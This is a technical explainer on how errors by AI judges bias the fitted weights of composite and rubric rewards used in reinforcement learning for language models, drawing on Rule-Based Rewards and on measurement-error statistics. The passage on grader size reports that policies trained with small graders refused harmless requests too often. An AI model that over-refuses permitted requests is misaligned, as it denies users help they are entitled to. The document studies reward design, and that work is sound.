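# How errors by AI judges distort the fitted weights of composite rewards

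## How a composite reward gets its weights

Developers of large language models usually end training with a round of reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. A scoring function gives the response a number, the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely. For a long time the usual scoring function was a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses until its scores predict those choices. Such a network combines everything people liked or disliked into a single number, which makes the network hard to interpret and oversee, as Go, Kruszewski and colleagues noted in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023).

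To build a composite reward, designers list criteria, which are yes/no properties of a response such as "contains judgmental language", and give each one a weight. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the response meets. If "answers the question" has a weight of 2 and "contains judgmental language" has a weight of −1.5, a response that does both earns 0.5. Many systems then divide the sum by the total of the positive weights and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes as the standard choice. Under any such sum, a response can miss an important criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. The weights determine how much each criterion can make up for another, and training pushes the policy toward the combinations that earn the most reward.

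The policy produces far more new responses during training than people could check, so a second language model, the judge, checks them. The judge makes a mistake when its answer differs from the true label, the answer that careful human review would give (itself an approximation, since careful reviewers disagree). A mistake about one response gives that response a wrong score. When developers fit the weights to data using the judge's answers as input, its mistakes also change the weights, and a wrong weight affects every response the reward scores.

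### Rule-Based Rewards, from propositions to weights

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), gives one of the fullest public accounts of such a fit. It describes a reward for teaching a chatbot when and how to refuse. OpenAI's use of the method in its own safety training dates back to the launch of GPT-4, according to the company's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

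The work began because human annotators fell back on their own habits when they lacked exact instructions. When ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, for example, some favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Mu and colleagues instead wrote the desired behavior down as rules. A "hard refusal", the right response to a request for malware, should contain a short apology, a statement of inability and little else. A "soft refusal", for users in distress, should acknowledge the user's emotional state. "Comply" is for harmless requests, including those that only sound dangerous.

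The rules are built on 21 propositions, which serve as the criteria, such as that the response contains a short apology, insults the user, or refers to a policy or law. The judge, which Mu and colleagues call the grader, is a language model fine-tuned only for helpfulness. It receives the prompt, the response and a description of the proposition with a few worked examples, and outputs yes or no. The reward uses the probability of a yes, so each criterion enters as a number between 0 and 1. Five more features represent overall classes of response: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. Mu and colleagues compute a value for each class by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions and rescaling across classes. Hard refusals have 20 features (15 propositions and the five classes), soft refusals have 23 and compliant answers have 18.

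For a completion c to a prompt p the total reward is

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where R_rm is the score of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, the φᵢ are the features and the wᵢ are the weights. R_rm has no weight of its own, which fixes the units: a weight of −2 on judgmental language cancels two points of the reward model's score. There is a complication, in that judgmental language also makes the "unacceptable" class more probable and the "ideal" class less so. Its full price therefore runs through several weights at once, and so does any mistake the grader makes about it.

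Fitting the weights takes responses whose rank is known in advance. Mu and colleagues had a model write them. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, they might order one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly drawn flaws, and one completion with the forbidden content itself. The rules supply the ranking. They did this for about 6,700 prompts, with four completions each, and then minimized a hinge loss:

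L(w) = average over ranked pairs of max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better))

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better completion leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a clean refusal 0.4 and a judgmental one 1.1. The weighted features must then add at least 1.7 more to the clean refusal than to the judgmental one, and a larger gap doesn't reduce the loss further. Mu and colleagues also applied weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, at the highest strength that did not raise the error rate on held-out data. The fitted weights are therefore roughly the smallest that keep the completions in the right order.

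The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. With about twenty weights and thousands of ranked pairs, sampling error is a minor concern. More data from the same judge reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the judge's errors, so the fit only settles more firmly on the same wrong weights.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the class weights by hand, evenly spaced from 1 for ideal down to −1 for disallowed, and tried ten times those values. The resulting policies were sometimes safer than the policy with fitted weights, but they generally refused more harmless requests. Fitting therefore improved at least the balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals.

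### Logistic regression on differences

The other common way to fit weights starts from a probability model of choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, the chance that someone prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

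If R is a weighted sum of criteria, the difference in rewards is the sum of wᵢ × (φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)). Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood is then logistic regression, with the feature differences as inputs and the recorded choice as the outcome. If judgmental language has weight −1.5 and two responses differ in nothing else, the judgmental one wins 1/(1 + e¹·⁵), or about 18%, of comparisons. A criterion that both responses meet, or both miss, cancels out of the difference. Anything that depends only on the prompt also cancels, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that preference data supervise only differences of rewards.

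Go and colleagues had a language model score responses on 13 features, including factuality, readability and bias, and added length as a fourteenth where it helped. They standardized each score, took differences within each pair of responses, and ran a regularized logistic regression on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets. Both datasets record people's preferences, so the model's judgments affected the fit only through the feature scores. They ran the procedure with both GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL as scorers. With the same preferences and feature definitions, the two models produced different coefficients, though mostly in the same order. This shows that a fitted weight depends on the judge as well as the criterion. It doesn't prove that judge error changed the weights, since the two models may also have understood "readability" differently.

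The choice between the Bradley-Terry loss and a hinge loss affects what "the right weight" means. Under Bradley-Terry, a weight is a parameter in a model of how people choose, and a century of statistics on measurement error in regression is directly relevant to it. A hinge loss has no such parameter, so the sensible benchmark is the set of weights the same procedure would have returned on true labels. The exact formulas for measurement error carry over only loosely to this case.

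A weighted sum may describe preferences poorly with either loss. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits a logistic model of this kind to learn what different sources of preferences prioritize, and notes that real trade-offs may vary from query to query. A single weight vector cannot represent that variation, even when it is fitted to perfect labels.

### Where the rubric rewards of 2025 and 2026 get theirs

Most recent composite rewards are called rubrics and use a new list of criteria for each prompt, and many have no fitted weights. Under the instructions for *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, human writers give each criterion a nonzero weight from −3 to +3. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model tag each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and set the tags' weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They called the result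 workable but brittle and hard to tune. Equal weights are also common, partly because they avoid disagreements over what the weights should be.

Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is a more elaborate way to have a language model choose the weights. It assumes that a model does badly at assigning numbers to a whole list at once but can judge which of two criteria matters more. ICW has the model compare every pair of criteria in both display orders. If the two verdicts agree on a winner, that criterion gets a fixed ratio α over the loser. Ties and disagreements get a ratio of 1. These ratios fill a square matrix, and the weights are its principal eigenvector, whose entries have ratios that approximately reproduce the comparisons. If the answers are too inconsistent (A over B, B over C, C over A), ICW repeats all the comparisons,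 showing the model its earlier answers and reasons, and keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

ICW weights beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on six preference benchmarks. Yang and colleagues picked α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have slightly inflated these gains. ICW weights also helped in training. A small Qwen model trained with them in its reward reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.5% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 19.1% with equal weights and 16.7% before training.

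ICW computes its weights from the prompt and the criteria before it processes any response, so misreading a response cannot change them. However, the judge's scoring still determines a weight's effect during training, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. If Δ is the gap between a judge's average score on responses that truly meet a criterion and its average score on those that do not, then meeting the criterion raises the expected reward by w × Δ, whatever the designers meant w to be.

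Fan and colleagues tested learned weights on a dataset with true labels for every criterion and official weights of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. They defined the correct ranking of responses by those official weights, so with a perfect judge the official weights would always give the correct ranking. With two real judges and five ways of combining scores, weights learned with Mu and colleagues' hinge loss put more groups of responses in exactly the right order than the official weights did in nine of the ten settings, and tied in the tenth. Part of the advantage may come from the small network that produced the learned weights, which could vary them from prompt to prompt. Still, the best weights for a fallible judge are not necessarily the true ones, and anyone proposing to correct a fitted weight has to account for that.

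Weights can also be learned from human labels instead of a language model's. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used chemistry exam answers that people had already graded criterion by criterion. The dataset lacked the criterion weights, so they recovered them by least squares from the teaching assistants' total scores. For three of the four questions, the fit explained at least 98.5% of the variance, with weights close to whole numbers. These results come from a setting where people labeled the criteria and the scorers computed totals by adding up points.

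### Terms for judge error

Suppose people review 1,000 responses for judgmental language and then compare their answers with the judge's.

| | Judge marks yes | Judge marks no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label yes | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| True label no | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge marks yes, here 180/200 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of false cases that it marks no, 760/800 = 0.95. Prevalence is the share of responses that truly meet the criterion, 0.20. Discrimination, or J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.85. A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge whose answers carry no information has J = 0.

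Plain accuracy, 94% in this table, is a poor substitute for J. If only 5% of responses contained judgmental language, a judge that always answered no would be 95% accurate but have a J of zero. When the judge's scores are yes/no, J equals Fan and colleagues' Δ, the gap between the average score on true cases and the average on false ones. Here that gap is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. For Mistral-7B, a small and now dated judge, they measured an average Δ of about 0.71, with wide variation between criteria. Some of that variation is probably noise, since they estimated each gap within a small group of candidate responses.

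A fitted weight depends on both how often the judge errs and whether its errors are related to people's preferences. Error is nondifferential if the judge's answer doesn't help predict which response people preferred once the true label and the other criteria are known. A judge that misses some sarcastic phrasings errs nondifferentially as long as annotators react to those phrasings exactly as they do to other judgmental language. Error is differential if the judge's answer still helps predict the preference. Suppose the judge tends to find judgmental language in long responses, annotators like long responses, and length is not among the criteria. The judge's false alarms then fall on responses that people favor, and a regression will attribute some of the appeal of length to judgmental language. Sensitivity and specificity can be identical in the two cases, so the confusion table alone cannot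 distinguish them.

### Three places where error gets in

Judge errors most obviously enter the fit through the criterion scores. Logistic regression works on differences between two responses' scores, so an error on either response distorts the difference. When neither response in a pair is judgmental, the true difference is zero. If the judge in the table errs independently on the two responses, its scores will still differ in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of such pairs. In Go and colleagues' setup, judge errors can enter only through these scores, because humans supply the preferences.

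Weights can also be fitted to preference labels that don't come from people. In some of its experiments, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fits linear reward weights to comparisons labeled by Gemini 3 Pro, using a majority vote over three queries per pair. Voting reduces random errors. If each query were wrong independently 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three queries to one model about the same pair are hardly independent, and voting cannot remove a misreading that all three share. Mu and colleagues' rankings are also in this category, because they come from rules about propositions, not from people's choices.

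The filtering of the fitting data is the least visible of the three. When Mu and colleagues prompted a model for a refusal with a particular flaw, it did not always produce one. So they checked each candidate with the rule-based graders, a moderation model and other quality filters, and resampled when the intended traits were missing. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but it means that the judge whose answers are used to fit the weights also helped determine which responses they were fitted on.

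Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 on ordinary responses, so that J = 0.75. Half the orders ask for judgmental language, and the generator produces it 80% of the time. The other half ask for responses without it, but the generator includes it 10% of the time. Only responses on which the judge's answer matches the order are kept. Of the kept responses ordered as judgmental, 97.1% truly are, and the judge marks all of them yes. Of those ordered as clean, 98.2% truly are, and the judge marks all of them no. People reviewing the kept responses would find a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.97 and a J of 0.95. The ranking instead compares the judge's answers with the orders, which would give a J of 1.

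The filter raises J from 0.75 to 0.95 without improving the judge, because it discards responses that the judge tends to get wrong, such as a faintly condescending refusal that the judge classifies as neutral, and keeps the flagrant ones. Nobody filters the policy's responses this way during training, so J falls back to 0.75. A weight fitted at a J of 0.95 then moves the expected reward by about a fifth less than the fitting data implied. A held-out test will not catch this if the test set comes from the same filtered pool, as it does with Mu and colleagues. Human labels on that pool would not catch it either, because they would confirm a J of 0.95 that holds only there. To catch it, people have to label responses that the judge did not help select, ideally the policy's own.

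## How random misjudgment shrinks a criterion's weight

Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, traces work on mismeasured variables back to the 1870s. The basic result is that random error in an explanatory variable pulls its estimated coefficient toward zero. The textbook proof assumes that the error is unrelated to the true value, as with a bathroom scale that reads a little high or low whatever the load. Error in a yes/no judgment can't meet this assumption, because the judge can only err toward no when the true label is yes, and toward yes when it is no. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) calls such error "necessarily nonclassical" for this reason.

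The coefficient still shrinks in the yes/no case. Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, worked out the least-squares bias and a correction for researchers who know the error rates from an outside source. Bollinger (1996) found that even when the error rates are unknown, the data limit the possible values of the true coefficient, with the uncorrected estimate as the lower limit on its size. Hausman calls the general pattern, in which estimates usually come out smaller than expected, the "Iron Law of Econometrics." For a judged criterion, the amount of shrinkage depends on much more than the judge's quality.

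### The attenuation factor for one criterion

Suppose people rate responses on a numerical scale, and the only criterion is judgmental language. Write T for the true label (1 for yes, 0 for no) and A for the judge's answer. The ratings follow

rating = a + wT + noise

and a developer who lacks T regresses the ratings on A. In a one-variable least-squares fit, the slope is the covariance of the rating with A, divided by the variance of A. If the judge's error is nondifferential, the noise is uncorrelated with A, which leaves

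naive weight = w × Cov(T, A) / Var(A)

where "naive" means that the fit treats the judge's answers as true labels.

Let π be the prevalence and q the share of responses that the judge marks yes, so that q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity). The variance of A is q(1 − q). T and A are both 1 in a share π × sensitivity of responses, so their covariance is π × (sensitivity − q). Substituting for q turns this into J × π(1 − π), where J is the judge's discrimination. The attenuation factor, the naive weight divided by the true one, is therefore

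λ = J × π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))

There is another way to write it. Cov(T, A)/Var(A) is also the slope from regressing the true label on the judge's answer, and when A takes only two values that slope is just the difference between two group averages:

λ = P(true | judge says yes) − P(true | judge says no)

The regression compares the responses marked yes with those marked no. Each group contains some responses that belong in the other, so the gap between the groups is smaller than it would be if every response were marked correctly. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, writes the same factor as one minus the share of wrong answers among the yeses, minus the share of wrong answers among the noes.

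A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has J = 0.80. If half of all responses meet a criterion, 90% of the judge's yeses are right and 10% of its noes are wrong, so λ is 0.80. If only 5% of responses meet the criterion, then out of 1,000 responses the judge marks yes on 45 of the 50 that meet it, but also on 95 of the 950 that don't. Only 45 of the 140 yeses are right, or 32%, while fewer than 1% of the noes are wrong, so λ falls to 0.32.

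A judge that is equally accurate on two flaws still changes the ratio between their weights if one flaw is more common. If people mind both flaws equally, and each has a true weight of −1.5, the common one gets a fitted weight of −1.20 and the rare one −0.47. A developer reading those weights would conclude that people mind the common flaw two and a half times as much. The loss compounds because the same judge also scores the policy. The rare flaw then lowers the policy's expected score by 0.47 × 0.80, or about 0.38 points, a quarter of the penalty under the true labels.

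Prevalence can also change between rounds of fitting. If training reduces judgmental language from 20% of responses to 5% and the developer refits the weight on the new responses, λ drops from 0.67 to 0.32. The weight roughly halves, although neither the judge nor people's preferences have changed.

For a rare criterion, nearly all of this damage comes from false alarms. Halving the false alarms in the 5% example raises λ from 0.32 to 0.48, while eliminating every miss raises it only to 0.34. For the same reason, J is not a substitute for λ, as some of Farahat's data illustrate. Farahat compared a language model's labels of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not with the field that employers fill in, within ten groups of postings. In the group where remote work was rarest, the model missed 44 of 60 remote jobs but wrongly flagged only 10 of 3,502 others. J was only 0.26 in that group,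 but λ was 0.60 because the model flagged few postings and was right about most of them (16 of 26).

Even those 10 false alarms may be an overcount. Farahat checked postings across the whole dataset that the model seemed to have flagged wrongly, and 86% were remote according to their own text, so the employer's field was wrong. Human labels for a rare criterion can have the same problem, since a few mistakes in the reference labels can look like a serious false-alarm rate in the judge. The formula also explains only part of the shrinkage in these data. In that same group, the true pay gap between remote and other jobs was 0.42 on a log scale. Attenuation alone would have reduced it to 0.25, but the gap between labeled groups was 0.14. Most of the remaining shortfall arose because the model disproportionately missed well-paid remote jobs. This is differential error, which λ doesn't cover.

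### Two responses to the same prompt

Comparing responses in pairs, as preference data does, can make the shrinkage much worse. Two responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. If the model lectures the user in one, it will probably do so in the other. Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels what the responses share, which is most of the signal, but it doesn't cancel errors that the judge makes independently on each response.

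Let r be the correlation between the true labels of the two responses. If the judge's errors are independent once the true labels are fixed, the same covariance calculation on differences gives

λ(pairs) = J × π(1 − π)(1 − r) / (q(1 − q) − J² × r × π(1 − π))

When r = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. For the 0.90/0.90 judge with a prevalence of 50% and r = 0.8, it gives 0.33, compared with 0.80 for single responses.

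The weight shrinks mainly because the judge reports differences that don't exist. Out of 1,000 pairs, the two responses truly differ in only 100, but the judge gives different answers in 244. Of these 244, it gets the difference right in 81 and backward in 1, and in the other 162 the responses do not differ. λ is the share it gets right minus the share it gets backward, (81 − 1)/244. People could estimate λ directly by checking pairs on which the judge's two answers differ.

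| Prevalence | True among judge's yeses | True among judge's noes | λ, single responses | λ, pairs with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Economists know this effect from panel data, where they compare a person or firm only with itself over time. Hausman notes, citing his 1986 work with Griliches, that such comparisons typically raise the noise relative to the signal. Here, the prompt corresponds to the person or firm.

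The assumption of independent errors matters a lot, though. Suppose the user's message contains an insult and the judge attributes it to whatever response follows. Both responses get a false yes, so their difference is zero and the error doesn't affect the fit. If all errors were shared like this on pairs whose two responses have the same true label, the 162 spurious differences would vanish and λ would be 0.98, with sensitivity and specificity still at 0.90 each. Real judges presumably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. A confusion table of single responses can't show where, because it doesn't record which errors occur together.

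Developers can also choose pairs in which exactly one response meets the criterion. The 0.90/0.90 judge then finds the right difference in 81% of pairs, the reverse in 1%, and no difference in the rest, and λ is again 0.98. Mu and colleagues did something close to this when they ordered completions with deliberately different flaws for each prompt. Apart from any effect of the filtering, their design protects the weights from random error far better than ordinary sampling from a chatbot.

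### From ratings to choices

In a Bradley-Terry fit the outcome is a choice, and the least-squares factor no longer applies directly to the weight. It does apply to the win rate. Suppose that nothing but this criterion separates two responses, and that the judge marks one yes and the other no. Sometimes the difference is real, sometimes it runs the other way, and sometimes the choice is really a coin flip. Averaging over the three cases gives

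P(response marked yes wins) = ½ + λ × (σ(w) − ½)

and the naive weight is the log-odds of that probability. With w = −1.5, a truly judgmental response loses 82% of comparisons with a clean one. At λ = 0.33, a response that only the judge calls judgmental loses 60%. The fit returns −0.42, which is 28% of the true weight and so a little worse than λ.

Random misjudgment shrinks the weights of strong preferences more than those of weak ones, which compresses the range of the weights. Even if people rejected judgmental responses every time, the responses the judge marked yes would lose only 66% of comparisons at λ = 0.33, so the naive weight on this criterion could not exceed about 0.68 in size. At λ = 0.80, the limit is 2.2.

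The analysis so far covers only one criterion. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, warn against the common belief that random misclassification always makes estimates conservative. It is guaranteed to do so in least squares with one explanatory variable, and also in the simple Bradley-Terry case above because the pairs are symmetric. With several criteria, or in nonlinear models more generally, even random error can push a coefficient away from zero.

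### The same errors under a hinge loss

Mu and colleagues used a hinge loss, which responds to error very differently. To isolate that difference, suppose the judge's scores for the two responses in a pair always differ by the same amount d. In a share e of pairs, the judge swaps the scores, giving the lower-ranked response the score that the better one should have received. Suppose also that there are no other features, no reward-model score and no weight decay.

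The logistic fit matches the observed frequencies. It sets σ(wd) equal to 1 − e, so the weight is

w = ln((1 − e)/e) / d

With d = 1, the weight is 3.9 when 2% of pairs point the wrong way, 2.2 at 10%, 1.1 at 25%, and 0.4 at 40%.

The hinge loss has its minimum at w = 1/d for all of those error rates. Until the correct pairs reach a margin of one, raising w lowers the loss on each correct pair and raises it by the same amount on each wrong pair, so the total loss falls as long as correct pairs are the majority. Beyond that margin, the loss on correct pairs stays at zero while the loss on wrong pairs keeps rising, so the fit stops there. The minimum stays at 1/d until e reaches one half, where every value between −1/d and 1/d minimizes the loss equally. Above one half, the weight changes sign.

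This insensitivity is some reason to prefer the hinge loss when the judge is unreliable, but it arises because the fitted weight does not depend on how strong a preference is. Fitted to people's choices, the hinge loss gives the same weight of 1/d to a flaw that loses 82% of comparisons and to one that loses 55%, so a developer who wants weights to reflect that strength can't use it this way. The loss makes more sense in Mu and colleagues' setting. Their rankings follow from rules, so with perfect scores e would be zero, and the logistic weight would grow without limit.

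The full fit is more sensitive to the judge's errors than this stripped-down version because it includes the helpfulness model's score, which varies from pair to pair. A pair's "shortfall" is the margin that the rule-based part still has to supply, or 1 minus the better response's lead on the helpfulness model. Because shortfalls differ, pairs stop affecting the fit at different weights. If every shortfall is positive and unrelated to the judge's errors, the loss is lowest where the share of correctly judged pairs still short of their margin equals e/(1 − e). For example, if shortfalls are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and d = 1, the weight is 4 with no errors, about 3.6 when e is 10%, 2.7 at 25% and 1.3 at 40%. The judge's errors shrink the weight here too, but while they are rare, they shrink it less than in the logistic case.

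Weight decay shrinks the weight further. Mu and colleagues set it to 0.05. If it works as an ordinary quadratic penalty, as it does in PyTorch's standard version of their optimizer, the pull toward zero is 0.05 × w. In the stripped-down case, the opposing force from the data is s(1 − 2e)d, where s is the share of pairs in which the judge's scores differ on the criterion. The weight therefore can't exceed 20 × s(1 − 2e)d. For a criterion that separates most pairs, this limit is so high that it hardly matters. If the criterion separates 5% of pairs and d = 1, the limit is 1 − 2e, so a 10% error rate lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Rare criteria are again more vulnerable to judge errors, but for a different reason.

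### Probabilities instead of yes and no

Both formulas have d in the denominator, which matters because Mu and colleagues' features are probabilities. A hesitant grader might give 0.6 to responses that meet a criterion and 0.4 to those that don't. Then d = 0.2, and the hinge weight is 5, compared with 1 for a decisive grader. Compressed scores can therefore inflate a weight, the opposite of attenuation. Weight decay limits the inflation somewhat, holding the weight to 4 when s = 1 and there are no errors.

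The inflated weight is harmless on the fitting data, since 5 × 0.2 is still 1. It becomes a problem when the policy produces responses that the grader scores more confidently. If two of these score 0.95 and 0.05, the criterion separates them by 4.5 points, which may outweigh everything else in the reward.

The two effects balance in an intermediate case, when the judge reports calibrated probabilities. Fong and Tyler, in *Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates*, list the conditions under which a regression on predicted values recovers the true coefficients. One is that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions themselves. Yes/no answers violate this condition, but calibrated probabilities satisfy it because 90% of the responses scored 0.9 are true cases. In the 50% example, if the judge reported 0.9 and 0.1 instead of yes and no, the least-squares factor for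 single responses would be exactly 1.

The remedy doesn't carry over to pairs. A score calibrated for each response on its own doesn't use the information in the other response. When the true labels have a within-pair correlation of 0.8 and the judge gives one response 0.9 and the other 0.1, the likeliest explanation is still that the two are alike and the judge erred on one of them. The factor in that case is 0.41, better than the 0.33 for yes/no answers but still far below 1. Fong and Tyler also caution that a classifier's probabilities usually track the truth more closely in the data used to build it than elsewhere. Mu and colleagues tuned their grader's prompts by hand on 518 completions that researchers had labeled, so its accuracy on those completions probably slightly overstates its accuracy on others.

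### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Mu and colleagues measured the accuracy of graders of four sizes on each proposition. Average accuracy rose with size, from 44% for the smallest grader to 68%, 75% and 94%. Accuracy on a single proposition could change far more from one size to the next. On "threatening language", the smallest grader scored 2.85% and the next size up scored 97.61%.

A grader that was right 2.85% of the time by actually reading the text would be an excellent grader with its answers reversed. It is far more likely that about 3% of the completions were threatening, that the smallest grader said yes to nearly everything, and that the next one said no to nearly everything. This is an inference from the accuracies, but four other propositions fit the same pattern:

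| Proposition | Smallest grader | Next size up | Largest grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 2.85% | 97.61% | 99.60% |
| Inability to comply | 5.64% | 94.41% | 98.29% |
| Disallowed content | 7.36% | 92.52% | 96.87% |
| Illogical continuation | 9.06% | 91.78% | 94.48% |
| Additional content | 91.67% | 8.15% | 88.81% |

In every row the first two figures add up to within a point of 100, as they would if the two graders gave opposite constant answers. A constant answer never differs between two responses, so it gives the fit no information, and a jump from 3% to 98% accuracy may have added none. On "additional content" the smallest grader is more accurate than the largest, presumably because a constant answer happened to be right most of the time for that proposition.

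High accuracy doesn't determine λ either. Suppose 15 of 518 completions are threatening and a grader makes two mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.6%. If both mistakes are misses, λ is above 0.99. If both are false alarms, only 15 of the grader's 17 yeses are right and λ is 0.88. With so few threatening completions, which kind of mistake shows up in a small labeled set is largely a matter of chance.

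A grader can also be more useful for fitting weights than its accuracy suggests. With the smallest grader, the fitted reward placed a flawed completion above the ideal one in only 5% of comparisons for prompts that called for a hard refusal, compared with 23% for soft refusals and 33% for prompts that called for a helpful answer. That grader's average accuracy was below that of a coin flip, so its yes/no answers are unlikely to explain the 5%. The fit probably used its probabilities instead. If a grader assigns a 0.97 probability of "yes" to threatening responses and 0.90 to others, its answer is yes for both, but the small difference still ranks them, and the weights can magnify it. The policies were uneven in a similar way, as Mu and colleagues found that training with small graders produced models that refused well but also refused too often.

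TeBlunthuis and colleagues give an example from social science. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, was 92% accurate on 448,000 news-site comments. When they replaced human toxicity labels with the classifier's in two regressions, some conclusions changed, and one regression showed a relationship that the human labels did not support. This was partly because Perspective more often wrongly flagged comments that disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity, so its errors were not purely random. Of 48 published studies they reviewed, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its estimates.

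### Why more comparisons don't help

Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the shrinkage, because none of the formulas for λ contains the sample size. In the paired example with a true weight of −1.5 and a naive weight of −0.42, a fit on 1,000 comparisons would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.68 to −0.17. With 20,000 comparisons, the interval would be about −0.48 to −0.36. Farahat drew 200 resampled datasets from the job postings, each as large as the original, and fitted the uncorrected regression to each. None of the 95% intervals contained the true coefficient.

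Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) studied the problem for Bradley-Terry fits in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Their agent can't see the true state of its environment and has to infer it, so the features that enter the reward are somewhat wrong. People's choices depend on the exact features, but the fit uses the inferred ones. Similarly, a fit that relies on an AI judge uses the judge's answers in place of the true labels.

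Zolnouri and Cayci's main theorem bounds the error in the fitted weights by a sum of three terms. One shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. The other two, which come from errors in the features and from a regularization term in the analysis, do not shrink as comparisons accumulate. This upper bound doesn't prove that the error persists, since the actual error might be far below it, but Zolnouri and Cayci also explain why it should. If the true weights are applied to the inferred features, the predicted choice probabilities are wrong on average, not just in individual cases. The fit therefore generally doesn't converge to the true weights, however much data it has. Attenuation is an example of this that is simple enough to solve exactly.

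They also ran a simulation with five features, between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, and five levels of feature error, repeating each setting 100 times. The error in the weights fell as comparisons were added, and at a given sample size it was generally larger when the features were less accurate. This pattern was clearest under the theorem's measure of error, which emphasizes directions in which the data vary more. When error was measured as plain distance from the true weights, the curves for different levels of feature error sometimes crossed. The simulation also introduced feature error through smooth shifts in inferred states, which differ from a judge's error of flipping a yes to a no, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

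## How one misjudged criterion changes the weights of others

A regression on several criteria divides the credit for people's preferences among them. When the judge misreads one criterion, part of its credit goes to any accurately judged criteria that tend to occur with it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with swimming-pool deaths, which are correlated with ice cream sales because hot weather increases both. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the correlation vanished once they controlled for the recorded temperature. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead, a partial correlation of 0.33 remained, because ice cream sales still carried information about the temperature that the ratings had missed. In 92% of 10,000 repeats, ice cream falsely appeared to be a useful predictor.

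### Two criteria, one of them misjudged

Suppose people's ratings follow

rating = β₁T₁ + β₂T₂ + noise

where both true labels are scaled to a variance of 1 and have correlation ρ. The judge reads the second criterion perfectly. For the first, the regression receives X₁ = T₁ + e, with an error e that is unrelated to T₁, T₂ and the noise. Let λ now stand for the reliability of X₁, meaning the squared correlation between judged and true values, so that X₁ has variance 1/λ. Least squares chooses weights b₁ and b₂ that reproduce the covariance of the ratings with each input:

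b₁/λ + ρb₂ = β₁ + ρβ₂

ρb₁ + b₂ = ρβ₁ + β₂

The second equation rearranges to b₂ = β₂ + ρ(β₁ − b₁). For every point that the first weight loses, the second gains ρ points. Solving the pair gives

b₁ = β₁ × λ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − λρ²)

b₂ = β₂ + ρβ₁(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

Dividing a judge's yes/no answer by J, the gap between its average answers on true and false cases, puts the answer in the form "truth plus unrelated error". After the division the gap is exactly 1, as it is for the true label, so the remaining error has the same average in both groups and is uncorrelated with T₁. It is also uncorrelated with T₂ as long as the judge's error rates on the first criterion don't depend on the second. Least squares uses only variances and covariances, so the formulas then hold exactly. The division rescales the first weight and doesn't change the second. Because of the division, λ here is J times the attenuation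 factor of the one-criterion case.

With λ = 0.7, ρ = 0.5 and β₁ = 2, the fitted weight on the first criterion falls to 1.27. If the second criterion's true weight is 0, its fitted weight is 0.36, and if its true weight is −0.2, its fitted weight is +0.16. In the latter case, purely random error in the judge's scores on the first criterion reverses the sign of the weight on the second, which the judge scores without error.

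### Why apologies earn credit for refusing

Suppose the first criterion is "actually declines the request" and the second is "contains an apology". Half the responses decline, and 75% of those apologize, compared with 25% of the rest, so the correlation between the two criteria is ρ = 0.5. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of about 0.92 on the first criterion then has a reliability of 0.7.

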